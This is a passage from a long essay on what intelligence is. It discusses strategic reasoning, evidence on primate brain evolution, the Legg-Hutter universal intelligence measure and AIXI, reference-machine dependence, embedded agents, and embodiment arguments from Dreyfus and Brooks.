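The updating works like this. Suppose Holmes escapes by getting off at Canterbury, and the two men later meet on the same line. Before the first chase, Moriarty thought it equally likely that Holmes was at level 0, and would stay on to Dover, or at level 2, and would get off early. He also allowed a 10% chance that Holmes would do the opposite of what his level implied. After seeing Holmes get off at Canterbury, Moriarty's probability that he is at level 2 is

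(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

So the chance that Holmes will get off early again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With the payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the chase, stopping at Canterbury is now worth 73 to Moriarty, and going to Dover is worth 18. If Holmes foresees this update, he will stay on the train, so Moriarty's evidence about Holmes is useful only if Holmes doesn't anticipate how Moriarty will use it.

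Predicting an opponent's moves well is also different from acting well on the prediction. Zhang tested this with short games in which two players take turns to stop or move on. He asked people to predict their opponent's next move, and then to say what they themselves should do given that prediction. A person can predict badly and still choose sensibly in light of the prediction, and the experiments supported treating the two abilities as separate processes. Choosing well given a forecast is ordinary decision-making, much as Rosenthal argued, so only part of solving a strategic problem involves reasoning about other minds.

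### Learning what others want

Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, gave an economic argument that an animal would not do better by learning from experience what works in each situation than by modelling other minds, despite the effort modelling takes. They compared individuals who learn other players' preferences with less sophisticated ones. In a closely related paper, *The Evolution of 'Theory of Mind'*, the naive type adapts to each game through repeated exposure to it, while the set of games players might face keeps growing.

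The naive type falls behind because it has far more to learn. Suppose one player chooses left or right, and then the other also chooses left or right, so the game has four possible endings. If each ending can be any of ten outcomes, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 different games. The second player's ranking of the ten outcomes consists of only 45 pairwise comparisons, and anyone who knows it can predict the second move in all 10,000 games. If an eleventh outcome appears, the naive player faces 4,641 new games, while the sophisticated one has at most ten new comparisons to learn. Robalino and Robson found that the advantage survives if the extra thinking carries a small enough penalty.

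The argument depends on novelty, since a naive player who only ever met the same few games could eventually learn them all. It also supports less recursion than it might seem to, because predicting the last mover in a game requires knowing what that player wants, but not what that player thinks about anyone else. Nor is the benefit limited to reasoning about minds. Someone who learns that unsupported objects fall has less to learn than someone who learns it separately for cups, stones and apples. The deeper advantage may be the ability to generalise, with other people's preferences as an especially useful case.

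### Diet, group size and the brain

Humphrey added a postscript on how to test his idea, which predicts that species with more complex social lives have more intelligent individuals. Wolves seemed to be an exception because they were very social but not correspondingly intelligent, and orang-utans seemed to be the reverse, but nobody had an agreed way to measure either quality. Biologists have since mostly relied on crude substitutes, using brain size for intelligence and group size or mating system for social complexity.

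Two studies claimed to support the social brain hypothesis, but one found the largest brains in monogamous primates and the other found them in species where both sexes have several mates. This disagreement interested DeCasien, who worked with Scott Williams and James Higham on a larger comparison that accounted for how closely species are related. They found that larger bodies and a diet of fruit went with larger brains, while mating system and group size didn't explain the differences in brain size. Fruit grows in scattered places at particular times and often needs peeling, so finding and eating it may take more thought than eating leaves. But fruit also supplies more energy for a large brain, so the result doesn't prove that difficult foraging led to larger brains.

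Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected to the usual statistical method because it assumes that species adapt instantly when their way of life changes. Their model allows brain size to lag by millions of years. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size didn't explain. Leaf-eating seemed to shrink brains, but this doesn't show that fruit-eating enlarges them.

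Social life mattered too, but not in the way Dunbar's measure, group size, would suggest. Among species that don't live mainly on leaves, those in which both sexes have several mates would have evolved brains about three times as large as those in which males hold territories covering several females' ranges. This assumes that both kept the same mating system throughout the 73 million years of primate evolution. Over the same period, a doubling of group size went with a 2.7% decrease in brain size. That decrease probably came from lemurs and their relatives, since it didn't appear in the other primate groups.

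Defenders of the social brain hypothesis reasonably reply that the two sides measure different things. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality was consistently related to absolute brain and neocortex size, while diet was related to brain size relative to the body. In their causal analysis, neocortex size predicted group size. This fits the idea that brain size limits how many companions an animal can keep track of, but it doesn't show that living in groups caused larger brains to evolve.

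Evidence from other animals is mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) compared wild fish within a species and found larger brains in the more social ones. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, studied 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Many live alone, die after breeding once and sometimes eat each other, yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates. Species in shallow water or on the seafloor had larger brains, but brain size was not related to measures of sociality. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and don't treat the correlations as proof of cause. The study does at least show that large brains can evolve without a complex society.

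Brain size is also only an indirect measure of the ability to reason about other reasoners. A 2025 study tested that ability more directly in macaque monkeys and found that socially tolerant and despotic species differ in temperament but have similar theory of mind (*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*).

### A model of human brain growth

Correlations across species can't settle why one species, humans, ended up with such a large brain. González-Forero and Gardner tried to answer this with a simulation. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain is expensive, but it holds skills, and she uses the skills to obtain more energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. The researchers let the pattern of growth evolve under every mixture of challenges, then looked for the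 mixture that produced adult brains and bodies of human size. This was the best match:

| Challenge | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Me against nature | Foraging alone | 60% |
| Us against nature | Foraging with a partner | 30% |
| Us against them | Two partners competing with two others | 10% |
| Me against you | Manipulating a peer | 0% |

The social challenges in the best-fitting scenario made brains smaller, so their 40% share doesn't measure how much social life enlarged the human brain. Brains shrank because partners could rely on each other's skills and put less energy into their own. Competition between individuals did enlarge brains in some runs, but it left bodies too small. When rivals became too capable, energy was so hard to win that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and females reproduced early instead. Humphrey's ratchet can therefore stop well before it produces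 a human.

The anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018) welcomed the method in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, but noted that the model leaves out culture, that some of its results are sensitive to details such as how skill turns into reproductive success, and that it has no clear bearing on other species. Culture could matter a great deal, because human-sized brains evolved in the model only when learning remained worthwhile as skills grew, and a store of shared knowledge might make that possible.

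A later paper, *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), gives more reason to doubt the percentages. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain that 12 of the model's 26 parameters come straight from measurements, while the shares of the challenges are the values that fit best. They know of no data on how early humans divided their time. Some of the simulated history also looks wrong, because the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles. Selection in the model favours fertility rather than large brains, and the brain grows as a by-product because the two are linked in development.

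The model has a more basic limitation as evidence for the claim about intelligence. Its individuals don't predict what others will do, and a rival is only a level of skill to beat. The simulation tests whether social competition can make a large brain advantageous overall, which isn't quite the same as testing whether reasoning about other reasoners can.

### Where intelligence came from and what it is

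All this evidence concerns why intelligence evolved, not whether it consists in reasoning about other minds. Under Humphrey's definition, an animal shows intelligence when it changes its behaviour through valid inference from evidence, which need not be about other minds. He thought that an ability which evolved for handling companions went on to produce philosophy and science, which would make it more than a social ability.

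Part of being intelligent is recognising when there is no other player. His examples show people getting this wrong by treating something that can't respond to them as a player. People try to bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice. A gambler keeps betting on red after a run of losses, as if the roulette wheel might eventually give in.

Conversely, if eating fruit turned out to explain every large brain in the animal kingdom, intelligence might still be strategic in nature, just as an organ's history doesn't determine what it does now. But the definitions used in game theory give little support to the idea that intelligence is strategic. *If more than Analytical Modeling is Needed to Predict Real Agents' Strategic Interaction* (Tagiew, 2011) treats strategic agents as a subset of rational ones. A rational agent needn't have any concept of a rational agent. It becomes strategic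 when it applies that concept to others, including to their reasoning about it. On this definition, strategic choice is one kind of intelligent choice.

A defender could reply that even a solitary octopus has to avoid predators and catch prey, which respond to what it does. The Inexact Sciences essay counts predators and prey as agents for this reason. Sociality usually means an animal's dealings with its own kind, so the cephalopod results do not rule out that hunting and hiding favoured large brains. But a crab can flee from an octopus without any idea of what the octopus expects. If that counts as strategy, far more of intelligence is strategic, but much less of it is recursive.

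## Measuring intelligence across all environments, and whether the machine matters

Whether a crab counts as an octopus's opponent matters only if a theory of intelligence treats players differently from the rest of the world. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that makes no such distinction. They reviewed dozens of earlier definitions and reduced them to the idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this idea into a formula that applies to people, dogs, chess computers and anything else that can receive and send signals. It is probably the most general account of intelligence that leaves out the body.

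### Success in every environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how good the agent's situation is, and the agent sends back an action.

One of their examples is a guessing game. The environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and each right guess earns a reward of 0.1. An agent that always guesses 1 can expect a total reward of 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while one that always guesses 2 can expect 0.25. An intelligent agent would also notice if the coins were biased, and change its guess.

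The formula adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. Game theory would call this rule a strategy.
- *μ* is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
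- Σ means that the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, such as the 0.5 above.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. It halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with an 11-bit program has half that.
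- *Υ*(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The measure needs weights because equal weight can't be spread over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 uses the same principle. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

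The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude learner that records which actions earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it does slightly better than chance in almost every environment. An agent that looks two steps ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns 16 times as much as resting would at that moment, with all rewards halving at each step. If resting now earns 1, then resting for two steps earns 1.5 and climbing then sliding earns 0 + 8 = 8, but an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs.

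Legg and Hutter's measure supports the claim that a theory of intelligence can leave out the body, but it weakens the claim that intelligence is strategic. Some of its environments, such as the slide, have no opponent, and it weights games against other players only by their simplicity.

The measure defines intelligence but can't serve directly as a test, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. A computer can keep improving its estimate but can't determine how close the estimate is to the true value.

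### AIXI's recursion

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter defined it first, and the measure grew out of it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes how it chooses an action:

1. It considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far, given the actions it took.
2. It gives each of these programs a weight of 2^(−length), so short programs count most.
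3. For each action open to it, it uses the weighted programs to forecast how the world might reply, then what it would do next, and so on up to some horizon.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

The third and fourth steps form a recursion. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action, *x* a reply from the world, *r*(*x*) the reward in that reply, and *ξ* the forecast from the weighted programs. Then

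*V*(*h*) = the largest, over all actions *a*, of Σ *ξ*(*x* | *h*, *a*) × [*r*(*x*) + *V*(*h*, *a*, *x*)],

where the sum runs over the possible replies and *V* is 0 at the horizon. This is minimax search with an average over the world's replies in place of the smallest value.

In the earlier minimax example, B was the better move against an opponent who picks the wrong reply more than about 56% of the time. AIXI would play B once it had learned that its opponent errs that often, and A against one who never errs. Hutter expected AIXI to behave this way in general, converging on minimax against a perfect player and exploiting a weaker one.

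AIXI doesn't need to know that it has an opponent to learn chess. Its environment consists of the other player, the rules, and a signal giving the result at the end of each game. Hutter sketched how AIXI would learn. At first it makes illegal moves, and if these end the game at once, it soon learns to avoid them. Then it learns which positions lead to defeat and tries to put off losing. Eventually it wins a game by luck, discovers the aim, and works out that minimax is best. This was an informal argument, not a proof, but *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that weaker versions of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a small form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

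AIXI therefore treats an opponent as one more program to identify. This works for any opponent a computer could simulate, which excludes a second AIXI. AIXI reasons about another player's reasoning only if the programs that best fit that player's moves happen to include such reasoning. Its own recursion alternates between its choices and the environment's responses, and would work the same way on the playground slide.

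The theory reduces AIXI's body to two lists of symbols, one for the actions it can send and one for the observations and rewards it can receive. Hutter imagined an agent that sees through a video camera and another that moves chess pieces with a robotic arm. In the theory, these agents differ from a share-trading program only in their symbols. An agent therefore doesn't need limbs or sense organs, but it does need an environment, because the formula for *Υ* adds up the rewards that environments return in response to its actions.

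AIXI's definition also doesn't account for the time needed to compute an action. Hutter designed a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for *t* steps per turn, so a turn takes roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps. With a limit of 100 bits, a turn takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running one program.

### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, one of AlphaZero's creators, and his co-authors Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that all the abilities associated with intelligence can be understood as helping to maximise reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) retells their example of a squirrel that hides nuts. The squirrel has to perceive, remember, move and deal with other squirrels, all of which help it minimise hunger.

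In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues argue that maximising a single reward number won't necessarily produce the ability of animals and people to weigh conflicting objectives. They add that a powerful AI system built to maximise one number would be more likely to cause harm. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and argues that maximising reward can't explain intelligence at all.

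The first objection is less damaging than it looks, because a single number can reward an agent for meeting more than one need. Suppose an animal needs both food and water. Its reward for the day could be the smaller of the two amounts, which would make it look for both. The sum of the two would be a bad reward, because ten units of food and no water would score as well as five of each. A single number does fail when the agent's preferences aren't orderly, for example when it can't compare an amount of one good with an amount of another. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) studies the related idea that all goals can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards. It works out what goals must be like for the idea to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes it.

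The reward signal is a more serious problem for a bodiless theory. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. In people, the body supplies a reward signal, such as pain from touching something hot. Legg and Hutter considered making the reward part of the agent, but a perfect agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They therefore put the reward in the environment. This makes the theory mathematically workable, but something must still supply the reward, as the body does in people.

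### A ranking that depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other. Many machines qualify, and a program that is short on one may be long on another.

Suppose, as a toy example, that on one reference machine environment X has a 1-bit program and so a weight of 1/2, while environment Y has a 3-bit program and a weight of 1/8. On a second machine, the lengths are swapped. Agent A masters X and earns no reward in Y, while agent B does the reverse. The two agents do equally well in all other environments, so those don't affect the comparison.

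| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

A is four times as intelligent as B on the first machine and a quarter as intelligent as B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that switching machines could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. One reason to expect this is that a switch lengthens any program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a ten-bit translator can change weights by a factor of about a thousand. An agent that only predicts will overcome a bad starting point, because the evidence keeps coming whatever it predicts,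 but an agent that acts may do something irreversible on its first move or avoid the actions that would have corrected its beliefs.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that these problems can be as bad as possible. In one proof, they construct a world that traps AIXI. AIXI always takes the same first action. In this world, that action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the weights used to score agents give this world 99.9% of the total, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

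A second proof keeps the scoring the same but changes the machine that AIXI uses to form its beliefs. For any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct beliefs under which AIXI thinks that departing from the policy will very likely bring a reward of 0 forever. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some tiny reward. It never corrects this belief, because an agent that always follows the policy sees the same things whether or not departures are punished. For example, AIXI will follow a policy that predicts only one in three bits of a series correctly, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

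By the same method, Leike and Hutter could make any computable policy, even one that does nothing, score almost as high as possible. They also proved that if one agent does better than another in some world, there is a computable world in which the other does better. So if two agents behave differently at a point both can reach, either can come out ahead, depending on the choice of weights.

An obvious remedy is to rule out unnatural machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that the ones in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to pick out a natural machine by how easily machines imitate each other, but proved that the calculation has no solution. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine doesn't help, since someone still has to choose the standard. Some bad machines also need only a short translator in one direction.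 When the tiny reward in the second proof is 0.001, the bad machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the good one, although the good machine can need many more to imitate the bad one.

Researchers could also agree on a standard reference machine, as they agreed on the metre, to give every agent a definite score. But unlike switching from metres to feet, which keeps people in the same order of height, switching reference machines can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

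Making AIXI explore more helps it correct bad beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists one method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its theories at random, weighted by how probable it considers each one, and acts for a while as if that theory were true. Leike and Hutter describe another exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the agent has to try actions it believes are very likely to be disastrous, and it could meet the guarantee by walking into a trap from which nothing better is possible. More exploration changes only how the agent behaves, so it doesn't help in choosing the reference machine used for scoring.

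### Software and what interprets it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the problem Leike and Hutter found results from a deeper mistake, treating intelligence as a property of software. He distinguishes an AI system's software *f*₁, the interpreter *f*₂ that runs it, and the world *f*₃ in which it succeeds or fails. Success depends on all three, *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so a claim about how well *f*₁ performs by itself has no definite meaning.

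Suppose a program is a single digit, either 0 or 1. One robot turns left when it reads a 0 and right when it reads a 1, and a second robot does the opposite. If the charger is on the left, whether 0 or 1 is the better program for finding it depends on which robot runs the program.

Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism, after René Descartes, who held that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland in the brain. In Bennett's view, AI researchers have replaced the mind with software and the gland with a computer. But software is only a state of hardware, and it does nothing until hardware runs it.

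His alternative is based on enactivism, the view that mind, body and environment can't be separated. He describes the whole system at once, using these terms:

- A fact is a set of possible states of the world, namely the states in which it is true.
- An abstraction layer is the part of the world in which the thinking takes place, such as one computer. Its vocabulary is a finite set of facts.
- A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together. Its completions are all the statements that contain it, including itself.
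- A task is a set of inputs, which are statements, and a set of correct outputs, which are completions of those inputs.
- A policy is a statement that limits which completions the system may choose. It is correct if it allows exactly the correct outputs.
- The weakness of a policy is the number of completions it has. A weaker policy rules out less.

Suppose a vocabulary has three facts that can all be true together: "umbrella up", "raining" and "sunny". A learner sees only the input "raining", and the correct outputs are the two completions that include "umbrella up". Two policies fit, "umbrella up" and "umbrella up and raining". The first has four completions, since it can stand alone or with either or both of the other facts, and the second has two. Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest policy that fits, which here is "umbrella up". If the full task turns out to be keeping people in the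 shade as well as dry, "umbrella up" also gives the right outputs for "sunny", while the narrower policy doesn't.

The weaker policy is also the shorter one here, but it needn't be. Bennett thinks weakness can give an objective measure where simplicity can't, because a policy's length depends on how someone writes it down, while its weakness depends on what it allows. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) reports that policies chosen for weakness generalised 110% to 500% better than those chosen for simplicity in experiments with binary arithmetic.

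The argument that weakness is the best possible guide assumes that every task is equally likely. In the umbrella case, if people put umbrellas up only in the rain, the correct outputs are exactly those that include "raining", and the narrower policy is right. Which policy generalises therefore depends on whether the learner is more likely to encounter parasols or ordinary umbrellas.

Bennett defends the assumption by arguing that any other distribution would mean that the environment prefers some goals to others. That doesn't follow. A climate can produce more rain than sun without valuing anything. Animals have to find food and avoid predators far more often than they face most of the tasks one could write down as lists of inputs and outputs. The arithmetic results suggest that weakness can still work when tasks follow a pattern, but they cover only one kind of problem.

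Treating tasks equally also creates a problem that Legg and Hutter avoid. The No Free Lunch theorem holds, roughly, that no method beats any other when averaged evenly over all problems. Critics cited it against Legg and Hutter, who replied that they don't weight environments evenly. Bennett can't give that reply because he does weight tasks evenly, so his result has to rest on how he counts tasks and policies.

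That count depends on the vocabulary. With the three facts above, "umbrella up" and "sunny" have four completions each. If we add a fourth fact, "night", which can be true together with "umbrella up" and "raining" but not with "sunny", then "umbrella up" has six completions and "sunny" still has four. The two statements are no longer equally weak. Much the same happened to agents A and B when the reference machine changed. Bennett responds by including the choice of vocabulary in what he measures. He places the upper limit of intelligence at a vocabulary that contains every fact, but concedes that nobody can build such a system, because anything real has a finite vocabulary. Even the full vocabulary depends on which states of the world count as different in the theory.

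Bennett's idea of embodiment is also minimal, since an abstraction layer can be an ordinary computer with no limbs or senses of its own. He argues that intelligence depends on hardware, which leaves open whether it needs anything like an animal's body.

### An agent that the world computes

Four years after Legg and Hutter's formula appeared in print, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring began to study agents that the world can alter. AIXI computes its actions outside the world it acts on, so nothing in that world can interrupt it, damage its memory or switch it off. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) point out that an agent that doesn't recognise such dangers may behave very recklessly. They removed the separation between agent and world in two steps.

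First they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then read and rewrite them. An outside computer with unlimited power still runs the code. Even at this stage, no agent can be the best in every environment, because for each agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

Then they removed the outside computer as well, so that the environment runs the agent's code by its own rules. The agent gets as much time and memory as the world happens to provide. Let *π* be the next state of the agent's code and memory, *h* the history of its earlier states, *ρ* the world's rule for what happens next, *u* the usefulness of the result, and *γ* a weight that keeps the total finite. The value of a history is

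*V*(*h*) = Σ *ρ*(*π* | *h*) × [*γ* × *u*(*h*, *π*) + *V*(*h*, *π*)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The best agent is the starting program of at most *l* bits with the highest value.

AIXI's formula alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over the world's responses, while Orseau and Ring's formula only averages. Once the program is running, everything it does is part of what the world does, so the only choice left is which program to start with. They conclude that whoever or whatever writes that first program makes the only genuine choice, and the programmers are part of the world too. The formula still uses recursion to calculate value, but the agent's strategic choices no longer appear in it. A program may do well by predicting its rivals, but the formula doesn't require or represent this.

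Orseau and Ring give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, part of which forms a pattern called its heart. The agent scores 1 for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. The agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them, and as it does, the border between it and the rest of the grid may blur or vanish. The theory then does not fix where the agent ends.

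This makes the machine matter directly, because damaging the agent's cells damages the agent. It doesn't solve the problem that Leike and Hutter later exposed, because somebody still has to supply *ρ*, and a different *ρ* could make a different program the most intelligent. Orseau and Ring suggest a mixture of all computable worlds, biased by whatever people know about the real one, but they admit that too little is known about *ρ* to solve the equation.

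### Many machines, one strategy

Functionalists, who think that a mind consists in what a system does and not in what it is made of, can reply to Bennett that many different machines can carry out the same strategy, so intelligence can belong to the strategy without belonging to any one of them. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". Ned Block described a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up its answers in a gigantic table, and John Searle argued that a system could give all the right responses without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a system succeeds in a huge range of environments, it has the ability they wanted to define. Their measure already counts understanding if it affects performance in any environment.

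This reply meets part of Bennett's objection. He is right that the digit 0 has no behaviour until a robot reads it, but the *π* in Legg and Hutter's formula is a rule that links histories to actions, not a piece of software. In Bennett's terms, it is closer to *f*₂(*f*₁), the program together with its interpreter. Legg and Hutter say it could even be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. Intelligence still needs some machine, but not a particular one. The first robot running 0 and the second running 1 both turn left, so they have the same *π* and the same score.

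The reply doesn't address the reference machine, which is used to measure how simple each environment is, not to run the agent. Replacing the machine that runs the agent with one that behaves identically leaves every score unchanged, but replacing the reference machine can put B ahead of A even though both behave exactly as before. The idea that only behaviour matters doesn't determine which environments should count most.

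Legg and Hutter also deliberately left time and memory out of their measure, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. In their framework, the world waits as long as the agent needs to choose its next move. In Orseau and Ring's, the world keeps changing while the agent computes, and a limit on the size of the starting program would exclude Block's table, which is far too large. Two machines that would eventually give the same answers can behave quite differently under these conditions. For example, Moriarty can't use his 60/40 mix if he is still working it out when Holmes's train reaches Canterbury.

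## The case that intelligence depends on a body

Animals rarely have time to calculate their best move. A tennis player who stopped to work out the angle of the racket would miss the ball. Those who think intelligence depends on a body say people and animals cope because their bodies handle much of what a theory of choice assigns to reasoning. They argue from skill, control and stakes: experts act without following rules, a well-built body prevents many problems that reasoning would otherwise have to solve, and nothing matters to a being with nothing to lose. Each argument can be made about people and animals or, more ambitiously, about anything intelligent, and only the second version rules out a strategist without a body.

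### From rules to skill

Beginners follow rules but experts don't, according to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*. He drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and described how an adult learns to drive:

1. The novice follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour.
2. The advanced beginner also uses signs that only experience teaches, such as the sound of a straining engine.
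3. The competent driver notices too much, so she chooses a plan and attends only to what bears on it. Leaving a motorway, she works out that she is going too fast and then works out what to do.
4. The proficient driver sees at once that she is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake.
5. The expert's foot eases off the pedal without any comparison of options.

On this account, the expert has replaced the novice's rules with thousands of fine distinctions between situations, each with its own response, rather than learned to run the rules faster. Dreyfus thought the same was true of chess. He cited an estimate that a master can tell apart about 50,000 types of position, and noted that excellent players can move every five to ten seconds without playing much worse.

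Dreyfus argued that an expert tennis player can aim for the right position without having it in mind. She feels a tension when her position is wrong and moves in whatever way reduces it. Merleau-Ponty compared this to a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each part of the film responds to the forces next to it. Dreyfus found a possible mechanism in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described brain activity as moving over a landscape shaped by past experience. The activity tends to run downhill into the nearest valley. The slope at each point gives the direction of improvement, so nothing in the brain has to represent where the bottom is.

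If Dreyfus is right, expert play involves little strategic recursion, as Kurzweil conceded about human chess. But this part of the argument isn't about bodies, since the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also plays without search and has no body. Dreyfus himself used simulated neural networks to show how experience could guide action without stored rules.

Dreyfus argued that the body helps determine which similarities people notice. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a learner needs some way to pick out the similarities that matter. He thought that people agree on these because they have similar brains, are satisfied by similar outcomes, and have bodies that lead them to meet things in a similar order. A child with arms, for example, soon notices what is within reach. In his view, a network with no front or back, and no feelings about failure, would very probably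 group things differently and so seem "hopelessly stupid" to people.

This claim concerns learning human skills and how a machine would appear to human judges. Dreyfus thought a bodiless network was very unlikely to succeed, but he did not try to prove that success was impossible. A network might also learn which things people see as similar from examples that people have sorted or described. It doesn't need this knowledge in chess, because the rules define success. The argument matters more for a strategist whose opponents are people. To predict Moriarty, Holmes has to see the situation roughly as Moriarty does, and a strategist without a body would have to acquire that view in some other way.

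### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a related argument by building machines. Most robots of the 1980s used their sensors to build a model of the world, planned with it, and then moved. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks proposed to leave out the model. He replaced it with layers of reactive behaviour that worked independently of each other, as Jordanous (2020) recounts in a historical study of the same title.

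One of his robots had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers:

1. The lowest layer avoids obstacles. It treats each echo as a push away from whatever caused it, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. It adds up the pushes and moves the robot away if the total is large enough. If something is directly ahead, it stops the robot.
2. The middle layer wanders. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random direction and treats it as a pull. It adds this to the pushes from obstacles and sends the result to the motors in place of the lowest layer's command.
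3. The top layer explores. It picks a distant place and replaces the random direction with one that leads there. When obstacles turn the robot aside, it measures the detour and corrects the direction.

Suppose a force of 1 pulls the robot north, and a wall to the east pushes it west with a force of 1/*d*², where *d* is its distance from the wall in metres. At two metres the push is 0.25, and the robot heads 14° west of north. At one metre the push is 1 and the angle is 45°. At half a metre the push is 4 and the angle is 76°. The robot steers away from the wall without a map. If the top layer breaks down, it can still wander safely.

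Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can sense a wall again does not need to remember it. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) named embodiment and situatedness as two cornerstones of this approach. Situatedness means dealing with the world directly instead of through a description.

For a pure strategist, the robot is an example of competent behaviour without any prediction of what others will do. But the slogan works for walls because the robot can sense them. Holmes can't see which station Moriarty has chosen until it is too late to respond. Other players' intentions are among the hardest things to observe, so they are what an agent has most reason to model.

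The method also had trouble with longer tasks. There is no record that Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory that collected empty drink cans, ever completed the whole job without a fault. Engineers found that the controller's upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change to the robot could mean redesigning the entire controller.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a direct reply to Brooks, agrees that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there cost less. If that is right, Brooks's results support the view that intelligence depends on contact with an environment, and a physical body is only one way to get it.

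### Walking without a controller

Even Brooks's lowest layer is a controller. The engineer Tad McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, described a machine whose walk comes from gravity and inertia alone. It has stiff legs with curved feet and a hinge at the hip. The legs form an inner and an outer set, which keeps the machine from tipping sideways. It walks like this:

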